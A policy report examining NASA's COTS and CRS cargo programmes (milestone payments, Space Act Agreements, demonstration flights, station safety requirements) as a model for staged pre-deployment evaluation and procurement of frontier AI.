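# NASA's Milestone Payments and Demonstration Flights as a Model for Certifying Frontier AI in Stages Before Deployment

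## What NASA did and what is proposed for AI

NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme helped private American companies develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station from 2006 to 2013. NASA paid each company a fixed sum for each agreed result it demonstrated, the last of which was a flight to the station, but did not buy the spacecraft. It bought the cargo deliveries under separate contracts called Commercial Resupply Services (CRS).

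Governments now also buy advanced AI from private companies, and several writers on AI policy want those purchases to depend on evidence of safety. NASA's arrangement looks like a model they could use. Whether it fits depends on what NASA did, in what order, and which powers it used at each step.

### The station's supply problem

A crew on the space station needs regular deliveries of water, food, clothing, spare parts and scientific experiments. For years the Space Shuttle brought much of this. On its last flight, in July 2011, it carried about 2,700 pounds of food and more than 9,400 pounds of spare parts, equipment and other supplies, according to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of the programme of that name.

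NASA had known for seven years that those flights would stop. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced plans for NASA to return to the Moon, go on to Mars, and retire the Shuttle, with retirement then set for 2010. Foreign spacecraft could fill part of the gap. The NASA Office of Inspector General, in *Commercial Cargo* (2013), named European and Japanese vehicles as the fallback, and Russia also had cargo spacecraft. But Congress wanted the country to depend less on Russian vehicles, and in 2005 it directed NASA to develop cargo transport by supporting American companies.

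An earlier attempt to do this had gone badly. In February 2004 NASA awarded $227 million, without a competition, to Kistler Aerospace, which had filed for bankruptcy protection the year before. *A 2006 NASA program shows how government can move at the speed*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, reports that a little-known company called Space Exploration Technologies (SpaceX) protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which also rules on federal contract disputes. GAO sided with SpaceX, and by July NASA had dropped the award. NASA still needed a way to supply the station, and now it also needed a fair competition. It had far less money than a government-built vehicle would require.

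### Who pays when the work costs more

NASA had usually bought spacecraft under cost-plus contracts, in which the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee as profit. In a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the sum beforehand, and the company keeps any savings and covers any overrun. Suppose a company expects to build a spacecraft for $300 million, but it ends up costing $450 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the $450 million and the fee. Under a fixed price of $320 million, the company must cover the other $130 million itself.

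According to Hackler, advocates of commercial spaceflight complained that cost-plus contracts gave contractors a reason to work inefficiently, because the agency paid for delays. But cost-plus can be justified when an agency orders a machine to its own detailed design and the builder has no other customer for it, since few firms would promise a price for something nobody has built. A fixed price shifts the risk of overruns to the company without reducing it, and a company that cannot absorb the overruns may fail.

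Michael Griffin, who became NASA Administrator in April 2005, wanted fixed prices paid in installments. He compared the arrangement to building an expensive custom house. The builder gets a little money to start, more after finishing the foundation, the frame, and the roof and walls, and the last payment only when the house is finished.

### Two instruments and three companies

Griffin set aside $500 million for COTS over five years. NASA spent it through Space Act Agreements, which are among the US government agreements called other transactions and are not subject to the ordinary rules of federal procurement. NASA could use them because, in law, it was investing in companies that would own what they built, rather than acquiring anything for itself. The companies had to invest too. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, SpaceX and Orbital Sciences had covered more than half of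 the development costs by 2013.

NASA signed its first agreements with SpaceX, for up to $278 million, and Rocketplane Kistler, for up to $207 million. Rocketplane Kistler, the successor of the firm that had lost the 2004 award, could not raise the private money it had promised. NASA ended that company's agreement after paying $32.1 million, held a second competition, and signed with Orbital Sciences, an established space company, for up to $170 million.

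CRS used a different legal instrument, ordinary fixed-price federal procurement contracts, under which SpaceX would fly 12 cargo missions for $1.6 billion and Orbital would fly 8 for $1.9 billion. NASA originally planned to help companies develop a service and then buy it once it was proven. Instead, it signed the CRS contracts before either company's new rocket had flown, but the operational flights waited until after the demonstrations. Most of the dates below come from the chronology in Hackler.

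| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2005 | NASA sets up an office in Houston to run the commercial cargo programme |
| August 2006 | NASA signs COTS agreements with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler |
| October 2007 | NASA terminates the Rocketplane Kistler agreement |
| February 2008 | NASA signs a COTS agreement with Orbital Sciences |
| December 2008 | NASA awards the CRS delivery contracts to SpaceX and Orbital |
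| June 2010 | SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket flies for the first time |
| May 2012 | SpaceX's Dragon capsule reaches the station on its final demonstration flight |
| October 2012 | SpaceX flies its first CRS delivery |
| September 2013 | Orbital's Cygnus capsule reaches the station on its demonstration flight |

### Terms from the space programme

A milestone payment is a fixed sum that the payer releases only when the company has demonstrated a defined result that meets written success criteria. The sum stays the same whether the company spends more or less than it budgeted for the milestone. GAO found in 2009 that milestone payments made up the vast majority of spending on COTS.

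A demonstration flight is a flight of the complete system, not just one part, made to show that it meets agreed objectives before routine service begins. The first flight of Orbital's Antares rocket, in April 2013, reduced the technical risk, but Orbital did not show that a Cygnus capsule could find the station and attach to it until the September mission.

An anchor contract is a large early purchase commitment by one customer that helps a supplier raise private money and build a business. The U.S. Code's *Commercial Space Competitiveness* chapter defines a similar arrangement, "anchor tenancy," in which the government agrees to buy enough of a commercial space product or service, for its own missions, to make a commercial venture viable. NASA's Commercial Resupply Services (CRS) contracts served as anchor contracts for SpaceX and Orbital, since investors regarded NASA as the only reliable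 customer for cargo flights to orbit.

A gate is a point at which someone withholds money, access or permission until stated evidence exists. Every milestone payment is therefore a gate on money, but even a demanding test is not a gate if its result has no consequences.

Certification is a responsible body's formal finding that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. In its traditional programmes, NASA itself certified that a spacecraft had met its requirements, often many thousands of them, and was ready for its mission. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) uses the word more loosely, to mean formal recognition, often after an audit, that a company meets an industry benchmark or quality standard. Such recognition gives a buyer information about the company but does not establish that a particular system is fit for a particular job. That job can be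 narrow. In the COTS competitions, for example, NASA listed carrying cargo outside the cabin, carrying cargo inside it, returning cargo to Earth and carrying crew as separate capabilities, and companies could bid on any combination.

### The proposal for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, writing software or searching a computer network for weaknesses. Any exact boundary between frontier models and others is a convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The US government has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", based only on a model's capabilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. Officials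 are to set the threshold for this category through a classified process.

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour before a given group of users receives it. The definition specifies a group because a developer may give a model first to its own staff, then to a few trusted partners or a government agency, and only later to the public. Developers run these tests themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also runs them by agreement with the companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements.

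The proposal would tie these tests to government purchasing. A government would pay an AI developer in stages, with each payment following a result that both sides had defined in advance, and would allow larger or more sensitive uses of the model only as evidence accumulated. An agency might begin with a small supervised trial on routine office work and move to classified or safety-critical work much later, if at all. This roughly parallels the NASA arrangement. Evaluation results would trigger the milestone payments, a trial under realistic conditions would serve the purpose of the demonstration flight, and the prospect of a large follow-on purchase would give the developer a reason to complete the process.

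No published work appears to apply the whole COTS and CRS arrangement to frontier AI, but there are partial proposals. The most direct is *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urges President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a completed pre-deployment evaluation. Godoy's Reuters report on the letter, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026), notes that CAISI's existing reviews are voluntary. Brundage and colleagues propose making independent audits part of public procurement, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Neither proposal includes milestone payments.

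Other proposals draw more directly on NASA's experience but have less to do with safety gates. Tomei and colleagues treat government purchasing standards as a way to govern AI, using NASA's Apollo programme as their case study. They conclude that a demanding customer with strict requirements raises the standards of its suppliers. In COTS, NASA did nearly the opposite, cutting its requirements to a minimum and letting the companies choose their own designs. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) recommends that Congress widen the Defense Department's power to use other transactions, the class of agreement that made COTS possible. Bowne's aim is to make the department a customer that AI firms want to work with, not to decide when their products are safe to use. The Center for Growth and Opportunity would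 open COTS-style programmes to every federal agency and suggests candidates from nuclear power to unmanned fighter aircraft, but does not include AI.

### Payment, government use and public release

"Gating" a frontier model can mean withholding government money, stopping the government from using the model, or keeping the model from everyone else. A government can easily do one of these without the others, and each relies on a different power. The three were clearly separate in the space programme.

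NASA's agreements with the companies let it withhold payment if a company missed a milestone, but the company could still continue at its own expense. SpaceX paid for the first flight of the Falcon 9 itself.

NASA's responsibility for the International Space Station gave it control over the use of the companies' spacecraft. Any spacecraft approaching the station had to meet safety and interface requirements. NASA otherwise supervised the companies lightly, but it checked compliance with these requirements as closely as it would under any other contract. A company could in principle have been paid for a dozen design reviews and still not have been allowed near the station.

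The companies needed launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration because the COTS demonstrations were not legally NASA missions. The FAA's job was to protect public safety and property, whoever the customer was. These licences are the closest equivalent in the space case to a requirement for approval before an AI system's public release, but they match it only loosely. They dealt with the hazards of a launch, and no agency had to decide whether cargo capsules were safe for the general public to use.

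A government buyer of frontier AI can use ordinary contract terms and internal rules to set gates on payment and on its own use. An agency can decline to pay for a model, or pay for it and keep it off sensitive networks, but the developer can still sell the same model to the public. A gate on release needs some other authority, which is unsettled in the United States. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly excludes any interpretation that would authorize mandatory licensing. However, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the same administration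 has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Some proposals use eligibility for federal contracts to enforce a rule about public release. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require a developer to complete the evaluation and be approved for release before it could win them. That can work only if the developer wants the contracts more than it wants to release on its own schedule.

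None of the three gates covers the harm a frontier model can do without reaching an outside customer. Brundage and colleagues point out that its developer may already be using it internally, or someone may steal it. Americans for Responsible Innovation call pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient" for this reason, citing an April 2026 case in which unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A cargo capsule still in its builder's factory posed much less risk to NASA.

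## How the COTS agreements paid for milestones

NASA opened the first COTS competition in January 2006 by asking for short proposals, with a limit of 65 to 90 pages depending on what a company offered to carry. A company offering to carry cargo in a pressurised cabin had to show it could deliver 8,400 kilograms a year to low Earth orbit, but it could choose the size of the vehicle, the number of flights and the launch site. Each company also proposed its own milestones and the payment it wanted for each.

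Twenty companies sent NASA 21 proposals. The agency's engineers knew how to judge the proposed rockets but had much less experience with business plans, so NASA hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, as an adviser. According to Hackler, Marty told the team that a company's ability to raise money mattered more than its technical ability, which contradicted what the engineers had learned about choosing contractors. NASA had about $485 million to award after overheads. Split between two companies, this would not cover either one's full development programme, so both would need private money to build their spacecraft.

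NASA chose six finalists from their written proposals. Its team then visited their facilities, questioned managers about their funding and negotiated the terms of a draft agreement, sometimes for days. It also let the finalists respond to the weaknesses it had found, and most finalists improved their ratings.

### Results, prices and proof

NASA's *Space Act Agreement* with Rocketplane Kistler, from August 2006, has 15 milestones worth $206.8 million. The company was developing the K-1, a reusable rocket it planned to launch from Woomera, Australia. The table lists ten of the milestones, and its last column gives the running total of all payments, including those for the five not listed.

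| Milestone | Due | Payment | What the company had to show | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme plan review | Sept 2006 | $7.3m | A briefing on management, schedule, financing, suppliers and risks | $7.3m |
| Financing round 1 | Sept 2006 | $7.3m | Complete documents, a bank statement showing the first payment, and conditions on later payments that NASA accepts | $14.6m |
| System requirements review | Feb 2007 | $17.5m | Successful review under NASA's engineering procedure | $32.1m |
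| Financing round 2 | Feb 2007 | $7.5m | The same proof as in round 1 | $39.6m |
| Critical design review, pressurised cargo module | Aug 2007 | $5.0m | Successful review under NASA's engineering procedure | $44.6m |
| Test readiness review, rendezvous software | Feb 2008 | $20.0m | Successful review under NASA's engineering procedure | $71.7m |
| K-1 complete and at Woomera | July 2008 | $20.0m | Confirmation that the vehicle is finished and delivered | $141.7m |
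| Risk-reduction flight | Nov 2008 | $25.0m | Successful completion of the flight | $171.2m |
| First demonstration flight | Jan 2009 | $25.0m | Every objective in the flight test plan | $196.2m |
| Second demonstration flight | March 2009 | $10.6m | Every objective in the flight test plan | $206.8m |

The financing milestones had the clearest criteria, since a bank statement could show whether a company had met them. Design reviews left much more to judgement. NASA's agreement with SpaceX has several pages of criteria for them, but at the critical design review, for example, the board had to find that the design would meet its requirements with "adequate margins at an acceptable level of risk", and competent engineers can disagree about what is adequate. NASA wrote the criteria broadly because it expected the designs to change, and it settled the details with each company closer to each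 milestone.

A company notified NASA 30 days before it expected to complete a milestone. For a major design review, it then sent its documents to a pool of NASA specialists who worked on COTS only when needed. The pool eventually grew to more than 100 people. The specialists had two or three weeks to file written objections, and sometimes filed as many as 600. Support contractors merged duplicates and removed objections outside the programme's scope. NASA's project executive approved the rest, and the company had to respond to them. The company chaired the final review board, and NASA's representative could block a decision only where it affected the space station or the safety of NASA crews.

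NASA alone decided whether to pay. It had 30 days to accept or reject a milestone, and a company that disagreed could take the dispute to a NASA associate administrator and then to court. After a demonstration flight, NASA's specialists reviewed the flight data before the agency paid. Once NASA had approved a milestone, the money could be in the company's account within three days, compared with 15 to 30 under an ordinary contract.

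Some early payments were close to advances. SpaceX's first milestone, worth $23.1 million, was a briefing on its management plan. NASA promised to judge the briefing within five days and pay within 15 days of the invoice. Both sides evidently understood that a young company needs cash before it has built anything.

### What NASA gave up

An ordinary contract would have given NASA more control. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, however, the agency may fund a Space Act Agreement only when no other instrument, including an ordinary contract, will achieve its objectives. NASA's lawyers therefore kept a careful record of why COTS qualified, which they soon needed when companies protested. Exploration Partners, a losing bidder, protested in 2006, and GAO replied that it could review whether NASA had used the right kind of instrument but not who had won. A year later, Rocketplane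 Kistler challenged the use of a Space Act Agreement, arguing that NASA was really buying research for its own benefit. GAO rejected this argument in January 2008 because it found that the main purpose of COTS was to build a commercial market.

Because of that purpose, the companies owned even what they built with NASA's money. While an agreement was in force, NASA could use a company's technical data only to judge its performance. The government would normally have owned inventions made under the agreement, but NASA promised to waive its title if the company asked. The government kept a free licence to the inventions, but agreed not to use it before the end of 2020 if SpaceX completed every milestone.

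If a company failed to perform, NASA gained the right to use the data for government purposes. In Rocketplane Kistler's case, NASA also had 180 days to buy property it had helped pay for, at a discount reflecting the government's share of the cost.

NASA also gave up the right, standard in many government contracts, to cancel "for convenience", meaning for any reason. It could end a COTS agreement only with the company's consent, after a failure to perform such as a missed milestone, or for reasons outside its control such as war, a national emergency or a lack of money from Congress. In return, its liability on termination could never exceed the next milestone payment. Investors would reasonably hesitate to fund a rocket if its main backer could withdraw at any time. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013),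 a presentation by NASA's programme managers and executives of both companies, credits the limits on termination and the generous property terms with attracting private capital.

NASA could terminate an agreement if the company missed a milestone, but it did not have to. SpaceX planned to finish in September 2009 but did not reach the space station until May 2012, and it paid for the extra time itself. As the dates slipped, SpaceX feared that NASA would cancel its agreement. NASA continued because SpaceX was still making technical progress and had a sound plan, and because new rockets are nearly always late.

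### Rocketplane Kistler runs out of money

Rocketplane Kistler had narrowly beaten SpaceDev to the second agreement. It described its K-1 as three-quarters built by weight, but its finances were weak. SpaceDev had a stronger business case but a less credible technical plan. NASA's senior advisers split evenly. Scott Horowitz, who made the decision, thought SpaceDev's complex design was a greater risk than Rocketplane Kistler's uncertain funding. The financing milestones helped persuade him because they would let NASA end the agreement early if the company failed to raise the money. NASA had followed Marty's thinking in writing the agreement but gave it less weight in choosing the company.

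NASA paid the company $32.1 million, which exactly matches the total for the first three milestones, the plan review, the first financing round and the requirements review. The company could not raise the money for the next milestone, a second financing round due in February 2007, and later missed technical milestones as well. NASA terminated the agreement in October 2007.

Within a month, NASA had opened a second competition. It received thirteen proposals and this time rejected four for their business plans alone. The final choice was between Boeing and Orbital. Boeing offered to bring cargo back to Earth and, as an option, to carry crew, while Orbital offered neither. But Boeing would have bought its launches from other companies, whereas Orbital was building its own rocket and already had the cash to finish it. Orbital's Antonio Elias recalled a sense of great relief when he explained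 this to the NASA team. NASA signed with Orbital in February 2008.

NASA could recover the money more easily than the lost time. Congress barred it from choosing a new partner until GAO had ruled on Rocketplane Kistler's protest, and gave the programme $76 million less than NASA had requested for that year. Orbital, the new partner, completed its demonstrations in September 2013, four and a half years after the K-1 had been due to complete its own in March 2009.

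This was the only COTS agreement that NASA terminated, and the first milestone the company missed was for raising private funding. The case is good evidence that staged payment can limit a buyer's losses when a supplier runs short of money, but much weaker evidence that it would catch an unsafe product, which is what a government buying frontier AI would mostly want it to do.

### What staged payment saved

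NASA had paid $32.1 million of the agreed $206.8 million, or 16 per cent, when the company ran out of money. It kept the remaining $174.7 million and could offer nearly all of it to Orbital. If NASA had paid in full at signing, the whole sum would have been at stake.

That comparison overstates the benefit of milestone payments, since few buyers would pay for a whole rocket programme on the first day. If NASA had paid each instalment on its scheduled date, whether or not the company had earned it, it would have paid $49.6 million by the end of September 2007. The other $157.2 million was not yet due. Requiring results before paying each instalment therefore saved $17.5 million up to that point. It may have saved more by forcing NASA to decide whether to continue, because a buyer paying by the calendar might have carried on into 2008, when several much larger payments fell due.

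Staged payment protects a buyer less as the work proceeds. The next table shows how much NASA would have paid, and how much it would still have held, if a company had stopped at various points. The figures for Rocketplane Kistler and SpaceX are based on their 2006 agreements. Those for Orbital are based on the list in Lindenmoyer and colleagues and leave out the milestones NASA added later.

| The company stops just before | Already paid | Still unpaid | Share unpaid |
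|---|---|---|---|
| Rocketplane Kistler's second financing round | $32.1m | $174.7m | 84% |
| Rocketplane Kistler's first flight | $146.2m | $60.6m | 29% |
| SpaceX's first demonstration flight | $198.1m | $79.9m | 29% |
| SpaceX's last demonstration flight | $270.7m | $7.3m | 3% |
| Orbital's demonstration flight | $167.5m | $2.5m | 1% |

By the time a spacecraft was ready to fly to the station, NASA had paid its builder almost all of the milestone money. NASA could have held back more until the end, but the companies would then have needed more private funding to get there, and Rocketplane Kistler failed because it couldn't raise enough. The final payments, $7.3 million for one company and $2.5 million for the other, are very unlikely to have been the main reason to fly. The delivery contracts were a much stronger incentive, worth well over a billion dollars to each company.

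### The milestones NASA added

Amendments that began in December 2010 added $118 million to each company's agreement. SpaceX's rose from $278 million to $396 million, for 40 milestones, and Orbital's rose from $170 million to $288 million, for 29 milestones.

By then NASA needed them much more than it had in 2006. The Shuttle was about to retire, and in February 2010 President Obama had announced the cancellation of Constellation, NASA's programme to build its own rocket and crew capsule. NASA's senior spaceflight official, Bill Gerstenmaier, described the extra money as "mission assurance" for deliveries that were becoming critical.

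Published figures for the additional COTS funding differ because they measure different things. A White House review committee recommended $200 million in 2009. NASA then asked Congress for $312 million, of which $12 million was to complete the original $500 million budget. Congress authorised the other $300 million. The two companies' new milestones account for $236 million of that, leaving $64 million for other purposes.

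The NASA Office of Inspector General gives another total for COTS spending, $743 million between 2006 and 2012. Its figures imply that by the end of the 2012 fiscal year NASA had paid SpaceX $396 million, Orbital $277 million and Rocketplane Kistler $32.1 million under the programme. These payments total about $705 million, so roughly $38 million went on everything else, including the programme office.

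SpaceX's extra money paid mostly for ground tests. NASA spent $25 million on testing the Dragon capsule in a chamber that simulates the vacuum and temperatures of space, and $20 million on vibration and acoustic tests. It spent $30 million on work on electromagnetic interference, the laser sensors that guide Dragon to the station, and the capsule's solar panels. Launch, test and production sites received $25 million, and improvements to how Dragon carries cargo received $18 million. Orbital's extra money paid for an additional flight, in which the Antares rocket would carry a dummy capsule before it carried a real one. NASA paid Orbital only $4 million for the flight itself, but $44 million for delivery of the rocket's main stages.

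In one sense, the additions did not weaken the fixed price. SpaceX's original milestones still came to $278 million, although NASA and SpaceX had rearranged them from 19 into 22. Each milestone added beyond those 22 was for a new result and had its own fixed price.

But the total NASA paid to get a working cargo service rose by 42 per cent for SpaceX and 69 per cent for Orbital. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had offered several of the added tests in 2006 but dropped them in negotiation because NASA could not afford them. The original price was low partly because it covered less testing. NASA's schedule dates four of SpaceX's new milestones to 16 December 2010, the month of the amendment, so the agency was probably paying in part for work already under way.

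The price was therefore fixed for each milestone but not for the whole programme. A buyer that depends on two suppliers will find it hard to refuse to pay for more testing that would make success more likely, and a supplier that expects this can bid low. Lindenmoyer and colleagues say the added work contributed directly to Dragon's success in reaching the station on its first attempt. That is plausible, but it is the judgement of people who ran the programme, and there was no Dragon flight without the added tests to compare against. They also concede that NASA could not easily have known in advance how much money to reserve for such changes.

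### Who paid, and what Falcon 9 cost

NASA's milestone payments to SpaceX and Orbital came to $684 million. That was less than half of the development costs, so the total must have been at least $1.37 billion. NASA had limited means of checking how much the companies themselves spent, because the agreements barred it from auditing their financial records. Only the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, could examine those records.

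Some of the companies' share came from sources other than investors. SpaceX told NASA in 2006 that prepayments from launch customers had already become a significant source of funds. Virginia, which wanted a spaceport, put significant money into the site Orbital launched from.

NASA's share of the funding still mattered. In 2007 it signed agreements with five losing bidders that included milestones and technical advice but no payments. Three withdrew in 2008, and one of them, SpaceHab, said it could not keep meeting its milestones with only its own funds. NASA had already ranked these companies below the winners, so money was not the only difference between the two groups.

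In *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011), NASA compared SpaceX's spending on its rocket with estimates from a computer model based on past NASA and Air Force projects. The model estimated that development would cost about $4.0 billion under a traditional cost-plus approach and about $1.7 billion under a more commercial, fixed-price one. SpaceX had reported spending about $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on its smaller predecessor, Falcon 1, and NASA said it had verified those costs.

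The large gap does not measure what milestone payments saved, because the $4.0 billion figure is a model's estimate rather than an actual cost, and the comparison leaves out the Dragon capsule. Even the model's fixed-price estimate was more than four times what SpaceX spent, so much of the difference must come from something other than the form of contract.

The savings most likely came from SpaceX's engineering. Lindenmoyer and colleagues report that the company made many parts itself when it thought suppliers charged too much. It also used ordinary commercial electronics with backups instead of the most expensive space-grade parts. When NASA had used a different cost model earlier, electronics and software drove a project's cost whatever else the estimators changed. A fixed price gave SpaceX a strong reason to look for such savings, but it could not guarantee that a company would find them.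 Lighter supervision also helped. The COTS office never had more than 14 civil servants and took 3 to 5 per cent of the budget, whereas a traditional NASA programme might spend 10 to 15 per cent on overheads.

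## Demonstration flights and the space station's safety requirements

NASA did not certify any of the new rockets or capsules as a whole during COTS. The FAA's licences covered only hazards to the public. NASA's COTS office judged only whether a flight had met its objectives, and its space station programme decided whether a capsule could approach the station. None of these findings established how reliably the rockets would reach orbit, and two later cargo flights failed to.

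### Rules for approaching the station

The strictest rules apply within about 660 feet of the station, a zone that NASA calls the Keep Out Sphere. A capsule this close could hit the station, and its thruster exhaust could contaminate or damage the solar panels.

NASA had promised to leave design to the companies, which was hard to reconcile with these rules. Hackler explains that NASA resolved the conflict by letting companies demonstrate their spacecraft anywhere in low Earth orbit. Only those that chose to fly to the station had to follow its rules. SpaceX, Rocketplane Kistler and Orbital all chose the station, as did most other bidders, because a visit there would help them compete for delivery contracts later.

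The rules had grown over decades of work with Russian, European and Japanese spacecraft to thousands of requirements over hundreds of pages. A start-up that had never worked with the station could hardly have absorbed them in time to bid. Valin Thorn, the deputy manager of the COTS office, had spent 15 years on the station programme. He and a few support contractors condensed the most important parts of the documents for the European and Japanese cargo ships into about 130 pages. NASA released the result on 25 January 2006, a week after it opened the competition, and said in the introduction that companies could propose reasons for changing a requirement or not meeting it.

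Thorn's document was a starting point for negotiation. From October 2006 Kathryn Lueders, who managed the station's dealings with visiting spacecraft, went through the requirements with each company. The companies could ask why a rule existed, and her engineers had to show that it reduced a real risk. In the summer of 2007 the station programme issued SSP 50808, a single volume of requirements for all private spacecraft. Lueders thought this helped because the programme had to justify each requirement and its wording to everyone.

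The companies also had to agree with NASA on what would count as proof that their spacecraft met the station's requirements. SpaceX, for example, needed to know what data would show that Dragon's software worked with the station's. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, estimated that there were hundreds of requirements, perhaps a thousand, and recalled years of discussion about how to prove that Dragon met them.

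Two rules that the NASA Office of Inspector General mentions show how NASA could be strict without designing the Dragon capsule. Dragon needed at least two working flight computers, and at least three of its four thruster pods had to work before it could approach the station. SpaceX used ordinary electronics with backups, and fitted three computers so that one could fail.

NASA's Safety Review Panel examined each spacecraft's hazards well before it flew. Lindenmoyer and colleagues list Orbital's first panel review just before the preliminary design review of the whole system, and its second just before the critical design review. Each panel review earned Orbital $10 million, four times as much as its demonstration flight. Orbital therefore had a good reason to deal with safety problems while it could still change the design cheaply.

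Letting companies argue for exceptions risked weakening the safety requirements. Mike Horkachuck, NASA's project executive for SpaceX, was responsible for helping the company succeed, but he also often mediated between it and the station's engineers and tried to influence how hard they pressed particular requirements. The station programme still controlled the rules, however, and Lueders's office could also enforce them through the delivery contracts. Hackler's history records few regrets about the process, but NASA published the history, and many of its sources had run the programme it describes.

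### SpaceX's flights

SpaceX first flew the Falcon 9 in June 2010 and made its first demonstration flight for NASA on 8 December. The objectives were to launch a Dragon capsule, manoeuvre it in orbit, bring it back through the atmosphere and recover it. Dragon orbited the Earth twice and splashed down safely, becoming the first American commercial spacecraft to return from orbit. NASA tracked the re-entry with a radar and a recovery ship from the Shuttle programme, partly so that engineers would have data if something went wrong.

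Dragon was then supposed to fly past the station without touching it in one demonstration. In another, a new Dragon would approach, attach and deliver cargo. In 2010 SpaceX proposed doing both on one flight with one capsule. NASA initially thought SpaceX was taking an unacceptable risk to save money. After months of negotiation, Bill Gerstenmaier, NASA's senior spaceflight official, approved the plan in the summer of 2011. Under the plan, Dragon would spend extra days in orbit and complete the fly-past objectives first. If it failed, SpaceX could still attempt the delivery on a separate flight.

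The compromise kept the order of the tests, but NASA would see one fewer launch and re-entry, and its engineers would have days rather than months to study the fly-past before deciding whether Dragon could go closer.

Dragon launched on 22 May 2012. It spent the first three days testing its manoeuvring and abort systems, establishing radio contact with the station and flying past it. On 25 May Mission Control in Houston cleared Dragon to begin its approach.

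Dragon measured its distance from the station with thermal cameras and a laser sensor called LIDAR, which times how long a pulse of light takes to bounce back. Shortly before the final approach, their readings diverged because the laser was picking up an unexpected reflection from the Japanese laboratory module. NASA would have aborted the approach if Dragon had continued with inconsistent readings, so SpaceX's controllers ordered it to retreat. Their programmers narrowed the laser's field of view to exclude the reflection and sent the change to the capsule. Dragon came in again, NASA gave the final "go", and the astronaut Don Pettit caught it with the station's robotic arm.

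SpaceX had tested its laser sensor on two Shuttle flights, in 2009 and 2011, and NASA had paid $15 million for extra milestones to test LIDAR, but the reflection still came as a surprise. This is probably the best evidence from COTS for flying a complete system in its real surroundings, since the problem depended on how one sensor detected one part of the station. The surprise did little harm because Dragon was approaching in stages and could back away. However, NASA then had to approve the approach of a capsule whose software SpaceX had just changed.

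NASA limited what it could lose by choosing modest cargo. The 1,014 pounds of supplies on board were less critical than the cargo on later flights, which eventually included live animals for experiments. NASA could not pay for deliveries under the COTS agreements, so the COTS office transferred $17.5 million to the station programme to buy them on the demonstration flights.

Dragon splashed down on 31 May with nearly 1,400 pounds of equipment and experiments. NASA finished checking the flight's objectives in August and made the last payment. According to the inspector general, the demonstrations met or exceeded every technical objective in the agreement, so NASA did not require another one.

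### Orbital's flights

Orbital tested its Antares rocket and its Cygnus capsule separately. It had originally planned to send a working Cygnus to the station on the first Antares launch, but NASA added an extra flight to the agreement. Antares made that flight on 21 April 2013, carrying a dummy capsule.

The first real Cygnus launched on 18 September. It deployed its solar panels and showed that it could abort an approach. About six hours before it was due at the station on 22 September, engineers found a discrepancy between the navigation software on Cygnus and on the station. Orbital and NASA postponed the arrival by a week, which gave them time to send Cygnus a correction and let a Soyuz bring three new crew members first. On 29 September, mission controllers in Houston allowed Cygnus into the Keep Out Sphere only after it had shown that it could hold its position and retreat. Astronauts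 caught it with the robotic arm when it was about 10 metres away and unloaded 1,543 pounds of cargo.

Both companies had a navigation problem on their first visit to the station and solved it in flight. A pass-or-fail record would list both flights as successes and leave out the problems.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every flight of a spacecraft has the same unknown chance of failure, p, and that the result of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A spacecraft that fails half the time has a 25% chance of succeeding on two flights in a row, so two successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 50%.

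Statisticians often rule out only those failure rates that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. The bound satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Flights without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Approximation, 3/n |
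|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too few flights |
| 2 | 78% | too few flights |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 78% bound for two flights shows that two successes, taken alone, are weak evidence against even a very high failure rate. It does not mean that the spacecraft will probably fail on its third flight. A company would need 299 flights without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%, far more than anyone would fly as a demonstration. The formula applies equally to repeated independent tests of an AI model, since nothing in it is specific to rockets.

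Under COTS, each company tested the part of the mission that could endanger the crew only once. Dragon flew twice for NASA but approached the station only once, and Cygnus flew once.

NASA had more reason for confidence than this calculation implies, because its engineers had also seen the designs, the ground tests and the data from each flight. The formula counts a flight that barely succeeds the same as one that goes perfectly, though engineers can learn a lot from the difference.

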